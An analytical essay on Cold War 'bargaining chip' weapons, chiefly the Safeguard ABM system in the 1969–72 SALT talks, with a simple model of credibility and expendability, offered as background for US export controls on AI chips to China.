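# Bargaining-chip weapons in Cold War arms control and what they suggest about AI-chip export controls

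## The arms talks of 1969 to 1991 and the weapons at issue

During the Cold War the United States built or kept several weapons partly so that it could trade them for concessions in negotiations with the Soviet Union. Such weapons are called bargaining chips. American officials justified missile defences, cruise missiles and a large land-based missile called MX at least partly as bargaining chips. Negotiators traded away a few of these weapons. The United States deployed and kept most of the others, and some of them led the Soviet Union to build more weapons.

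US export controls on AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models, now raise a similar question. Export controls are rules that forbid supplying listed goods, technology or computing services to certain buyers, or require a licence to do so. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began to require licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making advanced semiconductors. The rules also cover many AI chips from foreign factories that depend on American technology. Their stated purpose was to keep advanced computing from China's military, and they did not specify any concession that would end them. The United States could in principle relax them in return for Chinese commitments on AI, the kind of exchange it attempted with missiles.

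### Silos, submarines and bombers

Most of the Cold War talks dealt with strategic weapons, which in American usage meant weapons with intercontinental range. Both countries kept them in silos (reinforced underground launch shafts), on submarines and at bomber bases, a combination Americans call the triad.

The missile in the silo is an intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM. Its main rocket burns for three to five minutes, a smaller one corrects the course, and the warhead then falls, unpowered and unguided, reaching its target about half an hour after launch (Bunn and Tsipis 1983, *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*). Legally, an ICBM is a land-based ballistic missile with a range above 5,500 kilometres, which the SALT II treaty of 1979 equates with the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of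 the continental Soviet Union (*United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, American Presidency Project).

The historian Oyos, writing on President Jimmy Carter's arms talks, describes ICBMs as the fastest and most accurate part of the triad, but also the most vulnerable, because their silos could not move. Submarines were the least vulnerable, but they were harder to communicate with, and for a long time their missiles were too inaccurate to destroy a silo. Bombers were slow enough for a president to recall, but they had little protection on the ground.

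The United States and the Soviet Union divided their forces differently among ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and bombers. In 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs, 656 missile launchers on 41 submarines and about 600 long-range bombers, according to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967). The Soviet Union had few bombers and put most of its effort into ICBMs. By May 1972 it had an estimated 1,618 ICBMs in service or under construction, against 1,054 American ones, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' site. A limit on ICBMs therefore cut deeper into Soviet forces, while a limit on bombers cut deeper into American ones. Negotiators spent much of their time deciding which weapons to count and what to count them against.

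Two further types of weapon matter for the later talks. The first is the cruise missile, in effect a small pilotless aircraft with a warhead, which the SALT II text defines by its use of aerodynamic lift over most of its flight. It is slow, but it flies low and strikes accurately. It can be launched from a bomber, ship, submarine or truck. Oyos notes that American officials valued it as an inexpensive way to improve the bomber force. The second is the land-based missile with less than intercontinental range. American missiles of this kind in Western Europe could hit the Soviet Union, while Soviet ones could hit Western Europe but not the United States. One of the first disagreements between the two governments was whether such weapons belonged in a negotiation about "strategic" arms.

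### Why a force that could survive an attack seemed safe

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the analyst Albert Wohlstetter argued that deterrence depends on the number of weapons that would still work after the enemy's best attack. Those weapons would also have to receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory and get through its defences. Many people in the 1950s assumed instead that a handful of hydrogen bombs on each side would be enough to prevent war. Wohlstetter took up a journalist's example of a country with ten bombers facing an enemy with ten thousand missiles. He calculated that even if the bombers were kept at ten separate and heavily sheltered places, the chance that one of them would survive the attack aimed at it was about one in a million.

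McNamara made this the official standard. The United States needed what he called an assured-destruction capability, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing a surprise first strike. In 1967 he said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging over a megaton each, and that 400 of them would kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Leaving aside misfires and Soviet defences, an attacker would have had to destroy more than four-fifths of the alert force to bring retaliation below that level.

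If both sides have such a force, neither gains by shooting first, and neither has to fire early in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons. *SALT II*, a history from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, calls this condition strategic stability. Oddly, this makes a missile that hides at sea and can hit only cities stabilising, while a weapon that protects cities or can destroy the other side's missiles is destabilising, whatever its owner intends to do with it.

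Missile defence was the first technology to cause this worry. The term anti-ballistic missile (ABM) can refer to a single interceptor meant to destroy incoming missile warheads, or to a whole system of interceptors and radars. The American design of the late 1960s used a long-range interceptor to attack warheads above the atmosphere and a very fast short-range one to attack any that got through. The second worked inside the atmosphere, where the air separates light decoys from real warheads. Such a system can stop a weakened retaliatory force more easily than a full first strike, so a rival may see it as preparation for an attack.

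The rival can also build more missiles. In late 1966, McNamara told President Lyndon Johnson that the Soviet Union would have to answer an American defence of cities by enlarging its offensive force, leaving the United States no safer than before (*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*). He repeated the argument publicly in September 1967 while announcing a smaller system against China (excerpted in U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). McNamara could only forecast the Soviet response, but the United States was already responding to Soviet defences in the same way. The Soviet Union had begun to build an ABM system around Moscow, and the memorandum lists new American missiles with several warheads each among the measures to offset changes in Soviet forces.

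Those warheads were multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs. The term is also used loosely for the practice of putting several warheads on one missile, each aimed at its own target. The missile's small course-correcting rocket adjusts its path repeatedly and releases the warheads one after another. Part of the original appeal was that the defence would have more warheads to stop. Once the warheads became accurate enough to destroy silos, a single missile could also threaten several enemy missiles in a first strike.

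According to Bunn and Tsipis, one warhead from the best Soviet missiles of the early 1980s had a 63 per cent chance of destroying an American silo, assuming that nothing malfunctioned. Two independent warheads would both fail about 14 per cent of the time (0.37 × 0.37), so together they would destroy the silo 86 per cent of the time. Aiming two at each of 1,000 silos takes 2,000 warheads. If every missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses 2,000 missiles to destroy 860 and is worse off than when it began. If each missile carries ten, as the Soviet SS-18 did, the same attack takes 200 missiles, and each one used destroys more than four. The victim's missiles may also carry several warheads each, which makes every hit worth more. A more realistic reliability of 75 per cent lowers the two-warhead figure to 72 per cent, but the exchange still favours whoever strikes first.

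Analysts disagreed about how real the danger was. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), a bipartisan panel led by the retired general Brent Scowcroft, concluded that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all American silos with only part of its ICBM force. Responding to estimates of this kind, Bunn and Tsipis argued that an attacker could not be reasonably confident of destroying much more than half. For instance, an error in the estimated position of a missile field would shift every warhead aimed at that field in the same direction, and the first explosions could wreck warheads arriving later. The two conclusions are partly compatible, since a cautious defender plans for the attack going well and a cautious attacker plans for it going badly. In either case, the United States had about 5,000 warheads on submarines. On this evidence, the argument that silo vulnerability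 alone would tempt Moscow to attack looks weak, but the fear shaped American demands for most of two decades and was much of the case for MX.

### The sequence of talks

The two governments announced in July 1968 that they would discuss limits on missiles and missile defences. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia the following month postponed the talks, and delegations first met in Helsinki in November 1969.

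| Talks | Period | Signature | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) | November 1969 – May 1972 | Moscow, 26 May 1972 | ABM Treaty, in force until 2002; five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles |
| SALT II | November 1972 – June 1979 | Vienna, 18 June 1979 | Never entered into force; both sides pledged to keep to its terms |
| Anti-satellite talks | 1978–79 | None | No agreement |
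| INF (intermediate-range nuclear forces) | 1981–87, with a break from late 1983 to March 1985 | Washington, 8 December 1987 | Elimination of both sides' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |
| START (Strategic Arms Reduction Talks) | 1982–91, with a break from 1983 to 1985 | Moscow, 31 July 1991 | Ceilings on long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads |

Events outside the talks repeatedly affected their progress. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to stop considering SALT II, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)*. Soviet negotiators walked out of both INF and START in 1983, when the United States began to deploy new missiles in Europe. They came back in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* (Woolf 2020) gives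 the change of leader at least as much weight as the American weapons in explaining why treaties followed. In every case, a weapon's effect is hard to separate from other causes, since nobody can rerun the talks without it.

The means of checking compliance also limited what the two sides could trade. The SALT I agreements relied on "national technical means", chiefly reconnaissance satellites, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's means or hide its weapons from them. Satellites can count silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile, and SALT I capped launchers without limiting warheads. On-site inspections began only with the INF Treaty.

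### Who decides on the American side

The president conducts arms negotiations and can involve very few people in them. In the early 1970s a committee under Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, worked through American positions with the State Department, the Pentagon, the military chiefs, the CIA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Kissinger meanwhile bargained privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Garrity and Mahan use White House recordings in *Nixon and Arms Control* to show that Nixon and Kissinger kept this channel secret from the secretaries of state and defense and even from the chief American negotiator.

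A president cannot pay for a weapon in the same way. Congress votes the money each year and may give less or more than the president wants. In 1959 it added funds to begin producing an early ABM system, and President Dwight Eisenhower left $137 million of them unspent. In 1966 Congress again voted money to prepare for ABM production, while McNamara was still arguing against a full system. A weapon meant as a bargaining chip needs a public vote in Congress every year that the talks last. Soviet officials could follow the debate, while similar arguments on their own side stayed within the top levels of the party and the military.

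Treaties need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 of the 100 senators can block one. This gives influence to individual senators whose opposition a president wants to avoid. Before SALT II, Nixon let Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who favoured large defence budgets, choose the general who would represent the military chiefs in the talks. The SALT I Interim Agreement was an executive agreement, which avoids the two-thirds rule. Congress still used the occasion to demand, in the Jackson amendment, that future agreements give the two sides equal numbers.

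The armed services want to protect their forces, and they have influence with senators. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, recommended ABM deployment in 1966 against McNamara's advice. The OSD Historical Office reports that in the following decade they supported the SALT process on the basis that research and development on new offensive weapons would continue.

America's allies also had a stake in the talks. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and American leaders worried that West Germany might seek an accommodation with Moscow if it doubted that promise. When Soviet negotiators in SALT I wanted to count American aircraft based in and around Europe, the United States refused, because those aircraft offset Soviet medium-range weapons aimed at its allies. American weapons in Europe reassured allied governments as well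 as threatening the Soviet Union, so a president who considered trading them away had to weigh how both would respond.

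## What a bargaining chip is and what must hold for it to work

A bargaining chip is a weapon, or any other capability or measure, that one side (the holder) builds, keeps or threatens partly in order to give it up for a concession from the other side (the rival). Richard Hayes gave an early definition of this kind in *Equality + Bargaining Chips = Arms Race* (1974), covering forces that a country develops, deploys or maintains "in order to have resources in negotiations". He warned that "bargaining chip" was a label and not a precise concept.

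Some writers used the term more narrowly. The Christian Science Monitor's *The risky race for bargaining chips* (1983) defined a bargaining chip as something with little other use, which its owner can give up without much loss. Its example was the American naval base at Guantánamo in Cuba, which it described as only marginally useful to the Navy. The Cuban government has long wanted the base gone, which shows that something can be worth little to its holder and still matter to a rival. Few Cold War weapons fit this definition, because almost all of them had some military purpose; hence the word "partly". The article also focused more on the risk of building an expensive new weapon in order to trade it than on the risk of trading an old one, and the weapons at issue in the arms talks were mostly new.

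### The origin of the phrase

A bargaining chip is essentially something its owner trades for something else, as Fred Shapiro (2002) observed in *Bargaining Chip*, a post to a mailing list on the history of American words. Poker players bet with their chips and do not bargain with them. The lexicographer Enid Pearsons (2002), in *Bargaining Chip*, concluded that the phrase arose in talk about bargaining and took only its image from gambling, since a gambler also puts something on the table knowing that he may lose it. Baragona (2004), in *Bargaining chip*, quotes another contributor, John Baker, as saying that the early examples all come from international and labour relations.

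Dictionary.com dates the phrase *bargaining chip* to 1970–75, but Shapiro found it in a 1960 naval history, in a passage on what a new British government might do with the fleet after a defeat. The dictionary's date does match the SALT years, when the Nixon administration defended its ABM system to Congress as a bargaining chip. *The bargaining chip and SALT* (Bresler and Gray, 1977), published in *Political Science Quarterly*, made the subject an academic one.

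By then the phrase had a poor reputation among supporters of arms control. Scoville (1977) complained that bargaining chips had become the most effective justification for a weapon, particularly one of doubtful military value. *The bargaining chip theory* (1982), a Christian Science Monitor article by a participant in the talks, reports that virtually every strategic weapon program of the SALT decade was called a bargaining chip by its supporters, and that the United States deployed all of them in quantity except ABM. It cites two former chief negotiators, Gerard Smith and Paul Warnke, for the view that a weapon necessary for security needs no such rationale. An official's description of a weapon to Congress as a bargaining chip is therefore weak evidence that anyone means to trade it. A statement or private record of what the government would accept in return is better evidence.

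### Near relatives and borderline cases

A weapon wanted for itself is one that its holder would build without any talks and would not give up for any concession the rival might plausibly offer. Governments are rarely united on whether a weapon fits that description. According to The Christian Science Monitor, Kissinger wanted the air-launched cruise missile as a bargaining chip in the mid-1970s more than the Air Force wanted it as a weapon, since the Air Force preferred a new bomber, the B-1. Whether the missile was a bargaining chip could therefore change with the people in charge.

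A hedge is insurance in case the talks fail. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger asked Congress in 1974 for several research programs "as hedges against the unknown outcome of SALT II", and in the same report called specific programs the coin of arms control. Hayes counted the programs as bargaining chips, and they were plausibly both. The two purposes conflict only if the talks succeed. Someone who wants a hedge will then try to keep part of the program in case the agreement later breaks down, while someone who wants a bargaining chip has to give it up.

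A general show of strength does not offer to give up any particular weapon in return for concessions. Woolf quotes Marshall Billingslea, President Donald Trump's arms control envoy, who argued in May 2020 that the United States should keep modernising its nuclear forces during talks and could "spend the adversary into oblivion" if it had to. He named no program that an agreement would cancel. The build-up under President Ronald Reagan is harder to classify. Defence spending rose by 34 per cent between 1981 and 1986, and the administration presented this as the strength it needed in the START talks. It did not offer to trade away the build-up as a whole, but officials defended one part of it, the MX missile, as a bargaining chip.

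Punitive sanctions respond to something a rival has already done, and they can serve their purpose even if the rival never changes course. An export restriction can be a punishment, a bargaining chip or both. In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal described rare earth minerals as a bargaining chip in US–China trade talks (quoted on Thesaurus.com). If Beijing withholds the minerals in response to an American tariff, it is punishing the United States. If it offers to resume supply once the tariff comes down, the same restriction is a bargaining chip. Beijing may not have decided which purpose the restriction would serve when it imposed it.

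Unilateral restraint means giving something up without requiring anything in return. Hayes preferred this to bargaining chips, and suggested, for instance, that the United States could phase out its old B-52 bombers without replacing them and publicly challenge the Soviet Union to respond in kind. In *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip*, Cooper (2025) objects to a similar recent proposal for the United States to renounce new tactical nuclear weapons and withdraw those it keeps in Europe before negotiating with Russia about the rest. Russia has at least ten times as many such weapons, and Cooper thinks it would have no reason to negotiate once the United States had limited itself.

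The borderline case here is restraint on condition that the other side does the same. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) discussed the pause in nuclear testing that was then in force without a signed agreement. He thought each side would probably resume tests if the other did. If he was right, each government was trading its own restraint for the other's.

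### The five conditions

For a holder to exchange a bargaining chip for a concession, five conditions must hold at the same time:

- Demand: the rival wants the capability gone.
- Credibility: the rival believes that the holder will otherwise go ahead with it.
- Expendability: the holder will part with it at the price on offer.
- No cheaper answer: the rival cannot counter the capability for less than the concession would cost.
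- Enforceable exchange: each side can check that the other has done its part, and has a reason to go on doing it.

The best evidence of demand is what the rival proposes. Garrity and Mahan report that Moscow had wanted an agreement on ABM systems alone for some time and formally proposed one in December 1970. Moscow had a further motive, because such an agreement would have left it free to keep modernising its missiles.

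Demand also shifts with the balance of forces. Cooper compares 1967 with the early 1980s. In 1967 the United States led in nuclear forces and the Soviet Union seemed to lead in missile defence. President Johnson proposed freezing nuclear forces and giving up missile defence, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1980s the positions had reversed. The Soviet Union was ahead in missiles and feared American research on defences. It now favoured a freeze and limits on defences, while the Reagan administration opposed the freeze. Cooper concedes that the comparison leaves out domestic politics and many other factors. Still, it is a reason not to predict what a rival will want next year from what it wants or refuses today.

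A rival that wants a weapon gone does not have to negotiate about it. Woolf points out that the weaker side usually has other ways to improve its position, and that the Soviet Union expanded some of its forces while it agreed to limit others. The rival may respond with a countermeasure, like the additional missiles that McNamara expected in reply to an American ABM system, or with a bargaining chip of its own. Hayes thought a rival was especially likely to build its own chip when both sides insist on equal forces, because a country that trades a useful weapon for a mere bargaining chip ends up with less than equal forces. The Christian Science Monitor suspected that many of the Soviet SS-20 missiles aimed at Western Europe were bargaining chips, since there were more of them than any military task required. The article offers no evidence of what Soviet leaders intended, and a surplus of missiles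 can have other causes.

Schelling argued that arms control can be enforced without trust, mainly because each side expects the other to abstain only as long as it does too. For that to work, each must be able to see what the other is doing, and he expected simple, all-or-nothing limits to last longer than selective ones. Some limits can be verified only for a time. Hayes argued that the chance to ban MIRV was lost once the United States had finished testing it, because satellites could not see inside a missile and a ban could be enforced only by detecting tests. Inspection can also weaken a bargaining chip because, as Schelling noted, it may reveal that a side's weapons are less impressive than others had supposed.

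### Credibility against expendability

The two conditions that are hardest to reconcile are that a state must appear committed to a weapon and also be willing to give it up. Woolf describes this problem in her discussion of the ABM Treaty. Some analysts say the Soviet Union had a reason to negotiate because the United States was evidently committed to missile defence. Others credit the treaty to the use of the ABM system as a bargaining chip. Woolf calls these explanations somewhat contradictory, since the same system could not both demonstrate a commitment to missile defence and be expendable.

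A holder can intend to build a weapon if there is no deal and to stop if there is one, but the rival has to infer both intentions from the same behaviour. According to Hayes, credibility in practice takes vigorous research and testing, public argument that the weapon is needed, and steady progress without any sign of weakness. Each of these makes the weapon more likely to be built, and also harder to give up as money, completed work and convinced supporters accumulate.

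A small example makes the conflict easier to see. The numbers are invented for illustration and describe no real weapon.

Let D be the harm the rival expects if the program proceeds, and p the chance that it proceeds without a deal. Without a deal, the rival can either accept an expected loss of pD or pay A for the cheapest countermeasure that would remove the harm. It will therefore concede only if C, what it would lose by conceding, is less than both pD and A. The holder values the concession at W and keeping the program at K. Since the program has only a chance p of going ahead without a deal, the holder agrees if W is greater than pK. The table sets D at 100, C at 40 and W at 50.

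| Case | p | K | A | Most the rival will pay | Least the holder will accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 20 | 80 | 50 | 10 | Deal |
| Program in serious doubt | 0.2 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 4 | No deal: credibility fails |
| Program certain and highly valued | 1 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 70 | No deal: expendability fails |
| Cheap answer available | 0.5 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 10 | No deal: the rival builds instead |

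Demand can fail as well. If D were 30, the rival would not make a concession costing 40 even if the program were certain.

Leaving A aside, the two requirements together mean that p must be above C/D and below W/K. If K is 20, any p above 0.4 will do. If K is 70, p must be between 0.4 and about 0.71, and once K reaches 125, no value of p allows a deal. A holder that values its program highly will therefore trade only if it doubts that it will get the program anyway. This fits a 1982 Christian Science Monitor article, which observed that ABM, the only bargaining chip American negotiators had traded away, had also met extraordinarily strong opposition in Congress. However, a single case is only weak evidence.

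K can also rise without anyone growing more attached to the weapon. Suppose the finished program is worth 90 to the holder and costs 70 to build. Before work starts, K is 20. After the holder has spent 50, completing the program costs only another 20, so K is 70. If the spending has also convinced both sides that the program will be completed, p rises to 1, and the holder moves from the first row of the table to the third.

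The example assumes that both sides agree about p and that the rival must begin its answer before it knows whether the program will proceed. If the rival could wait, it would have to bear the 80 only half the time in the starting case. Its expected loss would then be 40, the same as from the concession, so it would gain nothing from a deal. It would also gain nothing if it saw a one-in-ten chance that the holder would build the program despite the agreement, because it would then lose 40 plus an expected 10, as much as it expected to lose without a deal. Iklé and Leites (1961), in *Political Negotiation as a Process of Modifying Utilities*, doubted that formal models could offer more than broad generalisations about political talks. As their title implies, negotiation can change what the parties want, so any of these values may change during the talks.

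### Why enemies might trade, and how a holder makes itself believed

In the starting case, both sides gain, although neither wishes the other well. This was the central idea of the arms control theory that appeared around 1960. Schelling argued in an essay that two enemies could share an interest in avoiding false alarms, reducing the advantage of striking first and saving money on weapons that cancelled each other out. He and Morton Halperin followed it with a book, *Strategy and arms control* (1961). Cooper takes from this generation of theorists the lesson that a government accepts a stable balance only once it is convinced that it cannot achieve superiority. He concludes that the United States has to compete in armaments before China or Russia will negotiate seriously.

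*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims in negotiations, disarmament, stability and advantage, and notes that governments have usually pursued several at once. The aim affects how a bargaining chip works. If the holder thinks a weapon makes war more likely, as McNamara thought a large ABM system would, then K is low or even negative and the holder can give the weapon up easily. But a rival that knows this may expect the holder to cancel the weapon without getting anything in return.

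The holder therefore needs to show that it will go ahead. James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their intentions believable. They can sink costs by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making a commitment that would lose them support at home if they broke it. In his model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Slantchev replies that military actions do both at once, which seems right for a weapons program that a president has paid for and publicly defended.

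*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two kinds of cost. Instalment costs fall due later, like the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are those the sender has already paid but can offset by carrying out its threat. For instance, a state that buys weapons before a war has paid early for something it would need in the fighting. Money spent on a half-finished missile is much like this, because the holder recovers its value only by finishing the missile. That spending makes the threat to build more believable, for the same reason that K rose from 20 to 70 in the illustration.

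Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults, who judged whether an imaginary country would carry out a threat of war. Reducible costs made the threat more believable even when they were low, while the others helped only when they were high. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, found that both of Fearon's signals affected how members of the Israeli parliament, as well as the public, judged resolve. But in an earlier experiment that Quek describes, participants were as likely to give way without a sunk-cost signal as with one.

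These studies concern threats to fight, but a bargaining chip also requires the rival to believe that the holder will stop in return for a concession. Money already spent cannot convey that, but a public commitment can if it states the terms for stopping. A leader who has promised to deploy a missile unless the rival removes its own would lose face by giving up the deployment for nothing, but not by accepting the stated terms. A dual-track policy uses this logic by preparing a deployment while offering to cancel or limit it by agreement.

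A holder may also gain credibility from a lack of control. Schelling remarked in *The Art of Commitment* that a government can sometimes get credit for being a little impulsive or unreliable. An American president could tell the rival that Congress and the armed services will insist on a weapon unless he secures a treaty. The rival may well believe him, but may then wonder whether Congress and the services would let him cancel the weapon after he signed.

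## A bargaining chip that was traded: Safeguard and the 1972 ABM Treaty

Richard Nixon proposed Safeguard, an ABM system, in March 1969. A president can gain credibility when Congress insists on a weapon, but half the Senate voted to stop Safeguard before the arms talks had begun. It still became the first weapon that the United States traded away in those talks, and declassified papers show that some of its own sponsors thought it was worth little.

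### From Sentinel to Safeguard

In 1965 the Army and Bell Laboratories, its main contractor, proposed a national missile defence. A panel of President Johnson's science advisers recommended against it because they expected Moscow to respond with more missiles and decoys. They also pointed out that China, which had tested its first nuclear device a year earlier, could evade the system with cruise missiles or missiles launched from submarines. McNamara accepted the advice at first, but political pressure for a defence soon outweighed it, according to Burr (2000), in *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago*, a collection of declassified papers.

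In September 1967, McNamara announced an anti-missile system against China, later called Sentinel, that would protect cities and, to some extent, Minuteman ICBM silos. By naming China as the threat, he avoided provoking Moscow and left the Joint Chiefs the prospect of a larger system later. The British defence minister, Denis Healey, privately told McNamara that the Chinese rationale did not persuade him.

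Nixon reviewed Sentinel in early 1969, renamed it Safeguard and put the defence of missile silos and bomber bases first. Kissinger had advised him that defending cities could start a costly arms race, but that protecting some of the Minuteman force was an "insurance policy". The full plan had 12 sites, though Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* counted 14, including Alaska and Hawaii. The first two were at Minuteman fields near Grand Forks, North Dakota, and Malmstrom Air Force Base, Montana. Later sites would defend more missile fields, Washington, and the rest of the country against an accidental launch or a small Chinese attack.

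The military value of the first sites soon looked poor. In a memorandum to Nixon, *FY 71 Safeguard ABM Deployment Decision*, Kissinger (1970) cited an Army analysis in which the first two sites would save only 20 Minuteman missiles from an all-out Soviet attack. The Army's cost estimate for the full system had risen from $10 billion to $11.7 billion in just over eight months. In April 1970, senior people at Bell Laboratories told the White House staff that they doubted the system would work, partly because its radars could not tell warheads from decoys.

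Kissinger recommended building more sites anyway. He thought ABM was the American weapon the Soviet Union most wanted to stop, and that holding back would weaken Moscow's reason to negotiate. The administration also faced the conflict between credibility and expendability when it defended the budget at home. Kissinger warned that it could lose Safeguard's bargaining value by appearing "either too intransigent or too flexible."

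### The votes in the Senate

In June 1968 the Senate rejected a one-year delay of Sentinel by 52 votes to 34, according to Voteview's *90th Congress > Senate > Vote 469* (1968). A year later the opposition had grown to half the Senate. The table lists the main attempts to stop or limit Safeguard, with the votes for each amendment first. The last tally comes from a Reuters report, *Nixon Wins* (1970), in the New Zealand newspaper *Press*.

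| Date | Amendment | For–against | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August 1969 | Smith: no money for Safeguard, even for research | 11–89 | Voteview |
| 6 August 1969 | Smith, revised: no money for Safeguard, but research on other ABM systems | 50–50 | Voteview |
| 6 August 1969 | Cooper–Hart: research, but no deployment | 49–51 | Voteview |
| 7 August 1969 | McIntyre: no purchase of operational missiles | 27–70 | Voteview |
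| 15 December 1969 | Smith: remove Safeguard from the appropriations bill | 36–49 | Voteview |
| 12 August 1970 | Hughes: no money for the first two sites | 33–62 | Voteview |
| 12 August 1970 | Cooper: remove $322.2 million for additional sites | 47–52 | Voteview |
| August 1970, a week later | Brooke: first two sites only, with no cut in money | 45–53 | Press |

Every amendment failed. The revised Smith amendment lost in August 1969 when senators split 50–50, because an amendment needs a majority. Vice President Spiro Agnew's vote against it made the result 50–51, as Time reported that month. Woolf credits Agnew with saving the program by breaking the tie, but the amendment would have failed without his vote. It would have passed if one senator had switched sides.

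In 1970 the Senate supported finishing the two sites under construction by almost two to one, but kept the money for additional sites by only five votes. The administration argued that its negotiators needed the expansion. Republican Senator Robert Dole (1970) told the Senate that Nixon's request for more sites had shown Moscow his determination, and he called ABM "a bargaining chip of the greatest importance". He quoted his colleague James Pearson, who had doubts but had decided to side with the negotiators because they called approval essential. Woolf also records the opposing argument, that funding research would be enough to strengthen the American position.

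Seven months earlier, the State Department had seen a danger in going to Congress. In *NSC Discussion of SAFEGUARD*, a briefing memorandum of 21 January, Spiers (1970) argued that another step on Safeguard would help the negotiators somewhat, and that delaying the next phase would do little harm as long as work on the first two sites continued. A refusal by Congress would hurt more than a delay, because if Moscow concluded that the system was unlikely to go ahead, its incentive to accept mutual limits might shrink "almost to the vanishing point". Spiers wanted the White House to count the votes first, ask for less if defeat was certain, and tell Congress that it would cut the program back in return for a satisfactory agreement.

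In the earlier illustration, p is the chance that the program proceeds. A delay leaves p roughly unchanged, but a lost vote lowers it sharply, so each request for more sites put the bargaining chip at risk. The administration told senators that the talks depended on the vote, which improved its chances of winning but made a defeat more damaging.

### An offer to defend only the capitals

By the autumn of 1969, opposition in Congress had changed the American negotiating position. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, had wanted an agreement that allowed all twelve sites, because they expected American electronics to make the US system far better than the Soviet one. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, they then gave up hope of building the full system soon and favoured a low limit, which would limit the Soviet Union to what Congress would fund for the United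 States. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency already wanted a low limit or a ban, because they considered ABM systems destabilising.

In April 1970 the United States proposed that each side defend only its capital. The offer was odd because the Soviet Union already had a system around Moscow, while the United States had none around Washington and was building at two missile fields that the proposal would rule out. Burr (2001), in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, calls the origins of the offer murky but suggests that Kissinger expected Moscow to refuse. A refusal would have helped the White House ask Congress for more sites. The evidence for this motive is indirect. In January 1970 Kissinger had reported that Moscow probably preferred a limited system against attacks by third countries, and Nixon wrote in the margin, "This is what they will insist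 on."

The Soviet delegation instead showed interest almost at once. Laird and one of Kissinger's aides worried that the news would leak and weaken support for Safeguard in Congress, since senators would see little reason to pay for sites that an agreement would close. Moscow firmly repeated its acceptance in August.

The administration then spent more than a year trying to back out of its own proposal. During the 1970 debate, senators had seemed willing to fund more sites if these defended only missile fields, and Laird and Packard came to regret the April offer. In March 1971 the delegation, on Nixon's instructions, proposed four American sites against one Soviet site. The Soviet negotiators thought this absurd, and the United States reduced its proposal to three sites and then two. That August, Kissinger admitted to Harold Brown, a member of the delegation, that he had "no military rationale"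 for the sites at missile fields. He kept insisting on them because the administration had asked Congress for them and because they put pressure on Moscow.

Laird and Packard had been most willing to trade Safeguard when they thought Congress would reject it, and they asked for more in return as its prospects improved. This is consistent with the illustration.

Nixon also declined to trade the whole system. The United States had offered a complete ban in 1970, and in July 1971 Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, showed informal interest in one to his American counterpart, Gerard Smith. A ban would have required Moscow to dismantle the system it already had. But the Joint Chiefs opposed it, and Kissinger thought Moscow would never agree. On 12 August Nixon told Smith to drop the idea.

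### Linking defensive to offensive limits

The two governments also disagreed about what the Soviet Union would give in return. Moscow wanted an agreement on ABM systems alone. Some American officials and outside experts would have accepted that as a first step, reasoning that neither side would need extra missiles to get through strictly limited defences. Nixon and Kissinger insisted on limiting offensive missiles as well, because the Soviet Union was rapidly adding ICBMs and submarine missiles while American numbers stood still. They regarded Safeguard as their leverage for stopping that growth.

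On 9 January 1971 Kissinger used his private channel to offer Dobrynin an ABM agreement coupled with a freeze on new ICBMs. Garrity and Mahan report that Dobrynin confirmed Moscow's agreement in principle in early February, although Soviet leaders still preferred a deal on ABM alone. Settling the details took until 20 May, when the governments announced that they would negotiate the two agreements together. Meanwhile, Nixon asked leading senators not to undercut him by opposing Safeguard, and he insisted that his staff suppress stories that the administration doubted the system.

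Some of Kissinger's staff doubted that Safeguard had much military value. In a January 1971 memorandum that Burr reproduces, two aides wrote that the program had to go forward because it could serve as a bargaining chip. They also cited an estimate that, against the worst threat projected for 1979, four sites would save only about ten more Minuteman missiles than no defence at all. They thought Congress was highly unlikely to fund a defence of the whole country, and they saw a risk of losing Safeguard altogether. An agreement, they added, would give the White House a "plausible rationale for abandoning" the four-site plan. The aides saw almost no value in Safeguard except as something to trade, and they thought the United States had to trade it before Congress cancelled it.

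The concession Kissinger obtained had gaps. The two sides left MIRVs unrestricted, and in his early talks with Dobrynin, Kissinger had casually agreed to leave submarine missiles out of the freeze. He later included them, but allowed the Soviet Union up to 62 modern submarines and 950 missiles, which Burr describes as the fleet Moscow had already wanted.

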